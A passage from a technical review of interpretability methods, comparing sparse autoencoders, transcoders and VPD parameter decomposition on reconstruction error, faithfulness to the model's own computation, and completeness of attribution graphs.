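The three explanations are equally sparse by the first count, but by the third, the VPD explanation is five times as large as the one from per-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD had the better trade-off under all three counts, so its lead does not depend on which count is used.

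VPD's lead may come from its training objective instead. VPD is trained on the model's final output, which is close to what this test measures, while the transcoders were trained on activations. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair to the transcoders, and the lead disappears when the transcoders are also trained on the final output.

The parameter count is also inconsistent across methods, because it includes the encoder vectors of a transcoder's active features but not the large network that selects VPD's subcomponents.

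No count of parts or parameters measures how hard an explanation is to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues use Occam's razor to prefer the explanation with fewer parts, but only assuming that the parts involve similar amounts of computational machinery. They concede that they have no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and that a short list of parameters may describe a complicated computation. Two subcomponents that meet at a layer of neurons can interact through thousands of nonlinear functions, and none of the three counts includes those interactions.

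## What the unexplained remainder contains

A loss gap measures how much worse a model predicts without the unexplained part, but not what that part contains. Some of it could be noise that the network never uses, and some could be structure that a larger dictionary or a better decomposition would find. The method could also introduce errors, as when an SAE picks the right feature but gives it the wrong strength. Researchers can ignore noise and search harder for structure, but they can remove the method's errors only by changing the method.

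### Predicting an SAE's errors

Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested how well a linear formula can predict the reconstruction error from the activation in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2024). They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took activations from 300 passages of the Pile, each 1,024 tokens long, skipping the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the formulas on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

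Their first formula predicts only the size of the error. It takes the dot product of the activation *x* with a fixed vector *a*, chosen so that

$$a^{\top}x \approx \|\epsilon(x)\|^2$$

This explained between 70 and 95 percent of the variance in the squared error, with the weakest results in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the number of active features, did much worse. Token identity did better only in the first few layers.

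A linear formula can predict a vector's squared length if the vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either off or on at a fixed strength. Suppose feature A has strength 3 when on and feature B has strength 2. If *a* points three units along A and two along B, its dot product with the activation is 9 when only A is on and 13 when both are on, which equals the squared length in each case. We would therefore expect the size of the error to be predictable if the error consisted mostly of nearly perpendicular, rarely active features that the dictionary had not learned.

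The second formula predicts the whole error vector with a matrix *B*, and it explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance. The share was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active features. The reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the activations, so Engels and colleagues checked whether *B* was only correcting for this shrinkage. If it were, the predicted error would point in the same direction as *x*, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

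They also compared SAEs of different widths on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared errors by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well. Larger SAEs thus tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, but with somewhat smaller errors.

### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

The matrix *B* divides the error into a linear part, *Bx*, and a nonlinear part, *n*(*x*), which is whatever *B* fails to predict:

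$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + n(x)$$

Suppose an SAE leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, and adding *Bx* to its reconstruction lowers this to 15 percent. Half of the error is linear and half is nonlinear. Now suppose a much wider SAE with the same L0 leaves 22 percent unexplained, or 15 percent with its own linear correction. The nonlinear part is still 15 points, but the linear part has fallen from 15 points to 7. Engels and colleagues attribute such reductions to absent features, which the smaller dictionary had not learned.

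In the middle layers of both Gemma models, they found that the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0 while dictionary width grew by orders of magnitude. When they extrapolated the trends to still larger dictionaries, some linear error also remained. They therefore divide the unexplained variance into absent features, linear error that persists at any width, and nonlinear error. Researchers can measure the nonlinear error of any SAE directly, but can separate absent features from persistent linear error only by extrapolating. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. It also fell when more features were active.

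To test whether the linear and nonlinear parts differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. They took both parts from one SAE with about 16,000 features, where the two were roughly equal in size. They also added each part back to the reconstruction inside the model, using a broader set of SAEs.

| Test | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting its squared length from the activation | Works better | Works less well |
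| Variance that a new SAE leaves unexplained | About 54% | About 59% |
| Interpretability of the new SAE's features | About 5 points higher | Lower |
| Loss recovered by adding it back | In proportion to its size, or slightly more | In proportion to its size |

The tests give consistent results, but the differences are modest. Even the linear error is hard to rewrite as a sparse sum, since the new SAE left more than half of it unexplained. The last row shows that the nonlinear part also matters to the model's predictions, but not why. Later layers may use information from it, or it may keep the activation within the range those layers normally receive.

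Engels and colleagues suggest an explanation in which an SAE's error has three sources:

$$\epsilon(x) = \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x) + \sum_{i\,\text{not learned}} w_i\, y_i$$

The sum contains the features missing from the dictionary, with directions $y_i$ and strengths $w_i$. Dense(*x*) is the part of the activation that is not a sparse sum of features, including noise. Introduced(*x*) comes from the SAE's mistakes about features it has learned. They propose that the nonlinear error consists mostly of Introduced(*x*), which would make it a product of the method.

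They tested this idea on artificial activations made from an SAE's own output, so they knew which features the activations contained. They hid some dictionary entries and added noise to either the activations or the reconstructions. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the introduced part had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. But the method failed on activations built from random directions, even without noise. It therefore works when activations resemble sums of SAE features, and how closely real activations resemble such sums is part of the dispute.

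Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. They first kept the dictionary but used a stronger search to choose the strengths of its features. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Badly chosen strengths are therefore unlikely to be its main cause, although errors in the dictionary's directions could be. They then used the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the network to predict the nonlinear error. Each SAE's outputs explained between 4 and 14 percent of it, so at least a little of the error reflects what the network had computed earlier.

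*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a later study, supports the idea of absent features. It trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone and ran the same tests. These SAEs left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and a linear formula could predict less of it. Some of the linearly predictable error of general-purpose SAEs was thus structure that a dictionary can learn when it covers fewer topics.

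### Whether the errors do unusual harm

A more worrying result came earlier in 2024, when Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions and, in other runs, moved each activation as far as the reconstruction had, but in a random direction. In the residual stream, the SAE errors changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee called the SAE errors "pathological" because an SAE with a small error could still distort the model badly.

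The result depended on the choice of random errors. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a completely random direction mostly misses the ones that matter. Heimersheim and Mendel, and later *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024), used more realistic perturbations, such as the difference between two random activations. Compared with these perturbations, SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

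SAE errors therefore do about as much damage as a realistic change of the same size. This removes the evidence for a special defect in SAEs, but it also counts against treating their errors as harmless noise, because noise spread evenly over all directions would have done as little damage as Gurnee's random errors.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE features. Small changes to a real activation barely affect the output, so each real activation sits on a kind of plateau. The artificial activations lacked these plateaus, even when their features had realistic statistics and geometry. A list of active features therefore leaves out something the network responds to, which could lie in the reconstruction error or in how features occur together.

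### Dense, curved and hidden structure

Sparse dictionaries are a poor fit for anything present on most tokens, because each active feature counts against sparsity. Some SAE features are nevertheless active very often, and researchers had suspected that these were artifacts of training. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many have identifiable roles, such as tracking a token's position or regulating how uncertain the model's prediction is. When they removed the directions these features occupy and trained a new SAE, few new dense features appeared, so the density seems to come from the model rather than from SAE training. Sun and Stolfo studied the features SAEs learn, not their reconstruction errors, but their results make it more plausible that the dense part of the error also contains something useful.

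Curved structure causes a different problem because an SAE feature is a single direction. A model may represent days of the week, for example, as points around a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that they could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with many narrow features.

If a dictionary can use only one feature for each point on a circle of radius 1, the error is at most 0.38 with eight evenly spaced features and at most 0.20 with sixteen. The extra features improve the reconstruction, but they describe the same circle. A linear formula could predict only about 5 percent of the variance in the eight-feature error, so nearly all of it would count as nonlinear, although it is completely regular. Because the error shrinks as features are added, curvature alone would not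 produce a constant floor unless wider dictionaries used their extra features for other things.

The usual measure of reconstruction can also hide how much is missing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied models in which a single direction holds most of the variance. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error lies elsewhere. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

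$$\frac{\text{share unexplained elsewhere}}{\text{share unexplained overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B this ratio is about 890, so one direction holds about 99.9 percent of the variance. The SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left unexplained 33 percent of the variance outside that direction, which the paper calls the content variance. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active features left between 12 and 33 percent of the content variance unexplained. The paper's remedy cut this error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 percent in the other models.

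A dictionary can miss features even in the part of the activations it explains. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Two common types of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary. TopK found 99.9 percent of the directions in the same setting, so the result depended heavily on the SAE's design. Studying the error alone would not have revealed that the first two had learned the wrong features.

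### What a parameter decomposition discards

No study of parameter decompositions has analyzed Δ, or the subcomponents that the masks remove, the way Engels and colleagues analyzed SAE errors. Shi and colleagues describe parameter decomposition as "unaudited by third parties" and list its ability to separate mechanisms from interference as untested.

Bushnaq and colleagues do have a theory about part of what VPD discards, which is that it is interference from idle circuits in superposition. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each shift some number in the network by 0.01, up or down at random. Most of these shifts cancel, and the typical total is

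$$0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$$

An optimizer that removed only the downward shifts would leave about 5,000 upward ones, which add up to 50. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that idle circuits are "somewhat" involved in the computation. They consider a short description without these circuits mostly faithful, because the circuits matter only under very particular removals on very particular inputs.

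They tolerate errors in the hidden activations because of the same theory. Training directly against these errors lowered them only from 0.41 to 0.33 under random masks. Scaling each subcomponent by its predicted importance instead of a random mask gave an error of 0.85. These figures are squared errors rather than shares of variance, so they cannot be compared with the percentages for SAEs.

The small improvement from training is consistent with both interference and thousands of small but useful contributions. A short list of subcomponents could not reproduce either.

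The loss rises by 0.22 when all the subcomponents with an importance of zero are switched off, which also suggests that the discarded parts are more than noise. Removing pure noise should not make predictions worse on average, unless later layers depend on its average value. Researchers could check for this by replacing each discarded contribution with its average over many tokens instead of with zero. If the loss stayed high, the discarded parts must carry information about the particular input.

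The other result comes from the search for harmful masks. After 20 steps of optimization, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the later masks made the model confidently wrong. The search had to use the same mask values for all 128 sequences in the batch, so noise peculiar to one input is a less likely explanation. With tens of thousands of masks to adjust, the masks may still be overfitted to that batch, and testing them on new text would show whether they are. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

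### Interference or a rare mechanism?

A subcomponent can have an importance of zero because it is noise or because its useful contribution is too small to outweigh the penalty that VPD's training puts on importance. At the end of training, the two penalties on importance added up to about 0.22 per token, or roughly 0.001 for each of the 205 important subcomponents. Marking a subcomponent as important therefore lowers the total loss only if it improves the match with the original output by about that much. The 0.22 rise in loss, spread evenly over the more than 9,700 discarded subcomponents, comes to about 0.00002 each. Training would discard contributions of this size whether they were noise or part of a real computation.

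Rare mechanisms are a separate problem because they may matter a great deal on the few tokens that need them. VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, so a mechanism needed once in ten million tokens would have appeared about 1,300 times, or in roughly one batch in 300. Even if VPD isolated it perfectly, its average importance would be 0.0000001, a tenth of the minimum at which Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as in use. Their automatic labels also cover only the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, because the others fire too rarely to label reliably.

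VPD may also fail to isolate such a mechanism. Since Δ is small, the subcomponents probably contain most of the mechanism's weights. But those weights could be spread over several subcomponents that mainly do other things, and the network that predicts importance might never learn to switch those subcomponents on at the right moment. The decomposition would then include the weights without showing what they do.

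Interference and rare mechanisms look alike on ordinary text because both have a tiny average effect. But removing a source of interference should change many predictions slightly, improving about as many as it worsens, while removing a rare mechanism should badly damage a few predictions and leave almost all others unchanged. The damaged predictions should have something in common, such as an unusual language or file format. To tell the two apart, researchers could remove one discarded subcomponent at a time, search a very large body of text for the tokens whose predictions worsen most, and test whether any pattern in those tokens predicts the damage on new text. They would have to remove groups of subcomponents to detect small contributions that work only in combination.

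Δ needs its own tests. Multiplying an activation by Δ is linear, so the linear formula that Engels and colleagues used would explain all of Δ's output. It would be more useful to find the tokens on which Δ most affects the model's predictions, and to check whether decompositions with different random seeds leave a similar Δ. If the same directions kept appearing in Δ and affected predictions on the same kind of text, they would probably belong to a mechanism that the subcomponents had missed.

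## Whether the reconstruction uses the model's own computation

A decomposition that left nothing out could still describe the wrong computation. Two programs can sort the same list with different algorithms, and a transcoder can likewise match an MLP's output through a different computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that matching outputs is a behavioral test, so it can distinguish two explanations only if they lead to different behavior. Components that sum to the weights don't show that a decomposition describes the model's own computation either, because adding a component for whatever the others miss makes even a lookup table of the training data sum to the weights. Better evidence comes from changing something inside the network and checking whether the explanation predicts the result.

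### The right output by the wrong route

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small case in which a transcoder goes wrong. The layer under study takes the absolute value of each input coordinate, with two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds the same two features per coordinate. Olah then made one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5 percent of the training data. The layer does nothing special with *p*, but the transcoder learned a feature for it alone, which adds this to the output:

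$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^{\top}x - b)$$

The sparsity penalty favors the memorized answer on *p* because that answer needs only one active feature, while the layer's real method needs three. Features that store the memorized answer appeared when the product of the repetition and the penalty was large enough.

With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, the memorized feature gives exactly the right output on *p*. If the first input coordinate rises to 1.1, the layer's first three outputs become (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. When Olah penalized differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, the memorized feature disappeared.

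Olah presents this as a preliminary result and doubts that a perfect match is desirable. In a network with superposition, a feature spread over ten neurons produces one large response and nine small ones, which come from the other things those neurons represent. A short description should leave out the small responses. Having to reproduce the true activations after every layer also limits how far a transcoder can diverge from the model.

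*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace in Gemma 3 4B. Most of the agreement came from "neuron features", whose read and write directions both nearly coincide with those of a single MLP neuron. The transcoders' other features matched the MLP's Jacobian poorly. This suggests that where a transcoder uses the model's own computation, it has often copied a neuron. In late layers, the model's own most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did, and using them required no additional training.

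The paper also argues that only neuron features recur reliably when researchers retrain a transcoder with a different random seed. This holds better for small dictionaries than for large ones. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 that recurred were neuron features, compared with 10,500 of 22,000 in a dictionary of a million.

Features that fail the Jacobian test can still show what the model represents, even if they misdescribe how it computes. For about 76 percent of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase, while single neurons almost never passed this check.

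### Perturbing the local replacement model

Error nodes stay constant when something else changes, so they cannot correct a wrong mechanism, and the local replacement model can respond to a change differently from the original. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement model at one token and compared the changes in later layers. They perturbed the residual stream along random directions, along directions that features read from, and along the output of an earlier feature. They consider the last the closest to what happens in normal use.

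One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 0.4, so the changes were probably about the same size but about 37 degrees apart in direction.

The discrepancies then compounded over the following layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could end up far off, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause, since the original model shrinks a vector that has grown too long and the frozen model cannot. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities, but their errors grew slightly faster after several layers. The attention patterns stayed fixed in both models, so these tests don't measure effects that work by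 redirecting attention.

Attribution graphs did better at predicting which features affect which others. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put all the effects in the right order. They compared only the sizes of the effects, so a graph could get the signs wrong and still score well.

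If a graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because the intervention uses the same vectors as the edge. That result is therefore weak evidence for the graph. A more informative test is whether suppressing A also weakens a feature C that depends on B. Ameisen and colleagues usually saw the effects they expected in their case studies, but setting a feature to zero often did too little, so they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that such experiments capture a mechanism only incompletely, even when the features play the roles that the graph shows. Taken together, these tests show that the graphs are a good source of hypotheses about nearby steps but can't be relied on for exact predictions many layers away.

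### Why cross-layer transcoders may skip steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that common sparsity penalties push CLTs to misrepresent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts. A CLT feature can write to every later layer, so an early feature can supply a later layer's output directly without any feature in between being active.

The shortcut also incurs a smaller penalty. In the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used, each feature's contribution depends on the length of all its decoder vectors concatenated. One feature with four decoder vectors of length 1 has a concatenated length of 2, while four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4.

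To show the effect, the researchers built a network by hand, so that they knew its steps. It takes four inputs, each −1 or 1, and computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR is true if the two values differ. The first layer compares the pairs and the second combines the results:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

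$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

A CLT trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, mapping the inputs directly to the final answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network represented the two steps separately.

Early readers questioned whether it matters if a CLT computes its output differently from the original model. One cared about a wrong mechanism only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an input on which the CLT and the model disagree. Another asked why the intermediate steps should matter if a single layer can do the whole task. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and that two different computations can give the same output even on new inputs.

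A shortcut written out by hand supports the reply. Take the sum of four terms, one for each choice of signs:

$$s = \sum_{\pm,\,\pm} \text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\big)$$

This sum equals *i* on the 16 training inputs and on every other input with values between −1 and 1. The two can differ outside that range. For example, at *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

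On an ordinary input where *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* and *d* are −1, the network and the shortcut both give 1. Setting *e* to 0 changes the network's answer to 0, but the shortcut still gives 1 because it never uses *e*. Using the shortcut to predict the effect of editing the first layer would therefore give the wrong answer.

The evidence from language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true steps. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds of transcoder also produced different graphs of how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a passage from the MIT software license. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, while the CLT graph looked like pure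 memorization, with connections running almost directly from the input tokens to the answer.

Suppressing the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented license that the model could not have memorized. The model therefore seems to use something like these features, although this does not prove that the rest of the per-layer graph is correct. Ameisen and colleagues give a similar example in their per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where features for Copenhagen activate one for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this exchange, and they say the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the exchange also happens in the model.

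One proposed fix is to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that four vectors of length 1 add 4 to the penalty instead of 2. A researcher who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers, so the form of the penalty may not be the main cause.

Another check is to use a task whose mechanism is already known. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons in GPT-2 small that help it complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". These neurons suppress years before the given one and promote later years. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a CLT for the same model had relevant features, but they divided the computation differently from the neurons. One of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the prediction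 only when the starting year was 11, which Goodfire compares to a special-case lookup. Goodfire selected all the features using a single prompt, so a selection based on many prompts might have looked more like the known circuit.

### Three ways to insert a reconstruction

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested for wrong mechanisms by changing the conditions under which a reconstruction has to work. They trained transcoders for the four-layer model on its final output, as they had trained VPD. Two of their protocols replace all four MLPs at once. In the clean-input protocol, each replacement receives the residual stream that the original model would have produced. In the error-propagating protocol, it receives the actual stream, including the errors of earlier replacements. A third protocol, single-layer, replaces one MLP at a time. A replacement that computed exactly what its MLP computes would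 do equally well under all three.

The table shows how much the model's cross-entropy loss rose. The figures for transcoders are for per-layer ones, and CLTs followed the same pattern.

| Method and training protocol | Tested as trained | Tested under another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean-input | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | about 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |
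| Transcoders, single-layer | about 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four inserted) |
| VPD | not trained for one protocol | about 0.32 to 0.42 under all three |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Suppose two layers each multiply their input by 3 and add the result to the residual stream. An input of 10 becomes 40 and then 160. If the first transcoder multiplies by 2.8, the second receives 38. The second can bring the total to 160 by multiplying by about 3.21, and training on the final output pushes it toward that multiplier. But given the original model's value of 40, it adds 128.4 instead of 120.

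Training the layers together seems to have caused most of the damage. The single-layer transcoders were also trained only on clean activations, but they lost much less when all four were in place. Unfamiliar inputs could still explain part of the damage, since none of these transcoders were trained on distorted activations.

The result counts most clearly against transcoders trained on the final output. The CLTs used for published attribution graphs learn to reconstruct each layer's activations, and Ameisen and colleagues chose that objective partly because they hoped it would keep the mechanisms close to the model's. These transcoders have less opportunity to compensate, but their errors still accumulate. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that, in an image model, both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders worked well when they replaced the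 last layers but did worse when errors passed through all the layers.

VPD's stability is a point in its favor, but it raised the loss by 0.42, while clean-input transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised it by only about 0.23 in their own setting. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this gap as an expected consequence of faithfulness, since a model that has learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors will do better on that pattern.

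VPD also had broader training. Its random masks cover anything from one matrix to all 24, so it was trained on conditions resembling all three protocols, while each transcoder was trained on only one. A transcoder trained on a mixture of protocols would be a fairer comparison. It might be just as stable, in which case varied training would explain VPD's stability, rather than having components that sum to the weights.

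The VPD results come from the method's own developers, who tested it on one small model. They have released their code and training logs, so other groups could repeat the comparison and add such a rival.

### Removing the parts marked unimportant

VPD is supposed to guarantee more than stability under three protocols: any combination of the parts marked unimportant should be removable. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 optimization steps to 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. On a geometric average, the masked model gives the tokens that the original favors about 2.3 times less probability at 0.83 and about 46 times less at 3.8. Text generated with the 20-step masks still made some sense.

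Some sets of supposedly unimportant parts ruin the output when removed together, so the claim that every combination of them can be removed is false for this decomposition. The claim holds much better for random combinations. A part with zero importance can usually be removed, but the model may still use it. The search could also remove the delta components, and the published totals do not show how much of the damage came from removing them.

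Bushnaq and colleagues do not want a decomposition to withstand every possible search, partly because an unlimited search could exploit interference noise. Another reason is that VPD tests rank-one pieces separately, so the search can remove one piece of a mechanism and keep another. A researcher who treated the mechanism as a unit would never do this.

They have no fixed threshold for how much robustness is enough, so they suggest starting from the removals people will want to make. For instance, someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove subcomponents that matter in biological text and would need the model to behave as before on everything else. The decomposition is robust enough for this purpose if such removals are rarely harmful.

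This standard is reasonable, but neither of the existing tests measures it. Someone erasing biology from a model would remove a group of related parts, whereas random masks are chosen without regard to how parts are related, and the search is for the most damaging group. The number of search steps is also not a natural unit of robustness, because a better optimizer might do the same damage in fewer steps, and Bushnaq and colleagues call theirs relatively primitive.

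### From single inputs to the whole model

Removability matters mainly because it would let researchers combine explanations. Suppose 205 subcomponents explain the prediction at one token, another 205 explain the prediction at a second, and the two lists share 50. A network that keeps both lists has 360 subcomponents. At the first token, 155 of these are parts that the original explanation left out and the combined one restores at full strength. The combined explanation works only if they don't disrupt the prediction there. The same applies at the second token.

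If any combination of unimportant parts could be removed, every such union would work, because each union is one choice of what to keep. Researchers could then continue merging until they covered the whole model.

In the four-layer model, this process starts with only the important subcomponents for each token, where the loss is 2.94, and ends with all subcomponents, where it is 2.72. The unions fall between these two sets, as do the harmful combinations that the search found. It is not known whether any useful union is among the harmful combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest aiming the search at sums of subcomponents that matter on other inputs in the same batch, which are close to the combinations that a merged explanation would need. Measuring the loss while adding the lists for one token after another would test the idea even more directly.

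Transcoders offer a different way to generalize, because the direct weights between their features are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found these weights hard to interpret. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens, so those connections probably play no part in the computation. When the researchers kept only features active on two-digit addition problems, most of the remaining connections were interpretable. However, these connections describe how the transcoder adds, which may differ from how the model does.

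A successful merger of VPD's explanations would avoid that problem, since its parts come from the model's own weights, but it would not yet show how the parts work together. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their attribution graphs record how strongly one part influenced another without giving the function that connects them. Nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph alone. To do so, researchers would have to describe how subcomponents combine at each neuron's nonlinear function. Preliminary results suggest that these interactions are simpler than the worst case.

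## Whether the circuit for a single prompt is complete

Merging explanations would be worthwhile only if each one were complete for its own prompt. Both families of methods present the explanation for a prompt as an attribution graph.

### How VPD builds a graph

The nodes of a VPD graph are subcomponents. Most prompts have hundreds of important ones, because VPD predicts what the model needs for its whole output at every token. To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and train new importance values for one prompt. In outline, they minimize

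$$-\log p_{\text{masked}}(y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}$$

where *y* is the next word they want to explain. Subcomponents that were unimportant for the full output stay at zero, and those that end training above zero become the nodes.

The edge from subcomponent *c′* to subcomponent *c* is

$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

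Here *a* is a subcomponent's activation, the dot product of its read direction with the incoming vector, and *g* is its importance. The asterisk means the derivative excludes every route through other subcomponents, so the edge measures only a direct effect. As in a CLT graph, an edge is the source's activation times its effect per unit, but VPD also multiplies by importance. If the source's importance is 0, the edge is 0, however much the source contributes.

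### Six subcomponents or 150

The four-layer model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues made two graphs of this prediction. For the first, which kept six subcomponents, they scaled each of the model's subcomponents by its importance during training, so any with an importance of zero was always absent. For the second, which kept 150, they used random masks and masks chosen by an optimizer, so unimportant subcomponents could return at any strength.

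| Probability of "her" | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Masks chosen to do harm | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small graph has six subcomponents and is easy to read. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", using attention in the fourth layer. The other two, in the third layer's MLP, respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. These routes match the two strongest in the large graph almost exactly. Deleting the last subcomponent of the first route from the original model changes its top prediction to "his", so the model uses that route. The six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost", although random masks reduce the probability of "her" there to 0.275.

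The problem comes from the subcomponents that the small graph omits. Harmful masks nearly eliminate "her", even though the optimizer can change only subcomponents that VPD had already marked as important for the prompt's full output, so it can't exploit noise in thousands of idle ones. Random masks alone do not expose the problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues pruned with random masks and no optimizer, they got a graph of 14 subcomponents that failed just as badly.

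The gap between 6 and 150 is partly because the penalty on importance was about 11 times heavier for the small graph. The large graph also had an advantage because it was trained against the kind of search that later tested it. Still, its contents do not look arbitrary, since 95 of its 150 subcomponents recur at the same positions in a graph of 160 made the same way for "The prince lost his crown."

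### Why a score above the original is a warning

A complete account of the prediction should reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its top prediction. If six subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.895 and the whole model gives it 0.586, the circuit must be missing something that favored other words.

Suppose "her" competes only with "the". A core group of parts gives "her" a score of 4, a promoter raises the score of "the" by 5, and a suppressor lowers it by 3. The difference between the two scores determines the probability of each word.

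| Parts present | Score of "her" | Score of "the" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Core alone | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Core, with promoter and suppressor at half strength | 4 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Core and promoter | 4 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Core and suppressor | 4 | −3 | 0.999 |

The core alone beats the full model because, without the promoter, there is nothing to suppress. Testing only the core would therefore suggest that the suppressor is useless. Random masks tend to restore both missing parts together, so the score stays high. An optimizer can restore the promoter without the suppressor, which lowers the score and shows that the core is incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly explain that the six-part graph fails because it does not suppress the routes that lead to other words.

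The example also suggests why the graph of 150 scores even higher. A graph must include the suppressor to withstand the search but can omit the promoter, and the suppressor without the promoter gives 0.999. Such a graph includes the parts that raise "her" above its competitors but leaves out the parts that support those competitors, so it doesn't explain why the model gives "her" a probability of only 0.586. The training objective favors such graphs because it keeps improving until the probability reaches 1. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a version that uses KL divergence to match the model's full output distribution, which would penalize overshooting, but they did not use it for these graphs.

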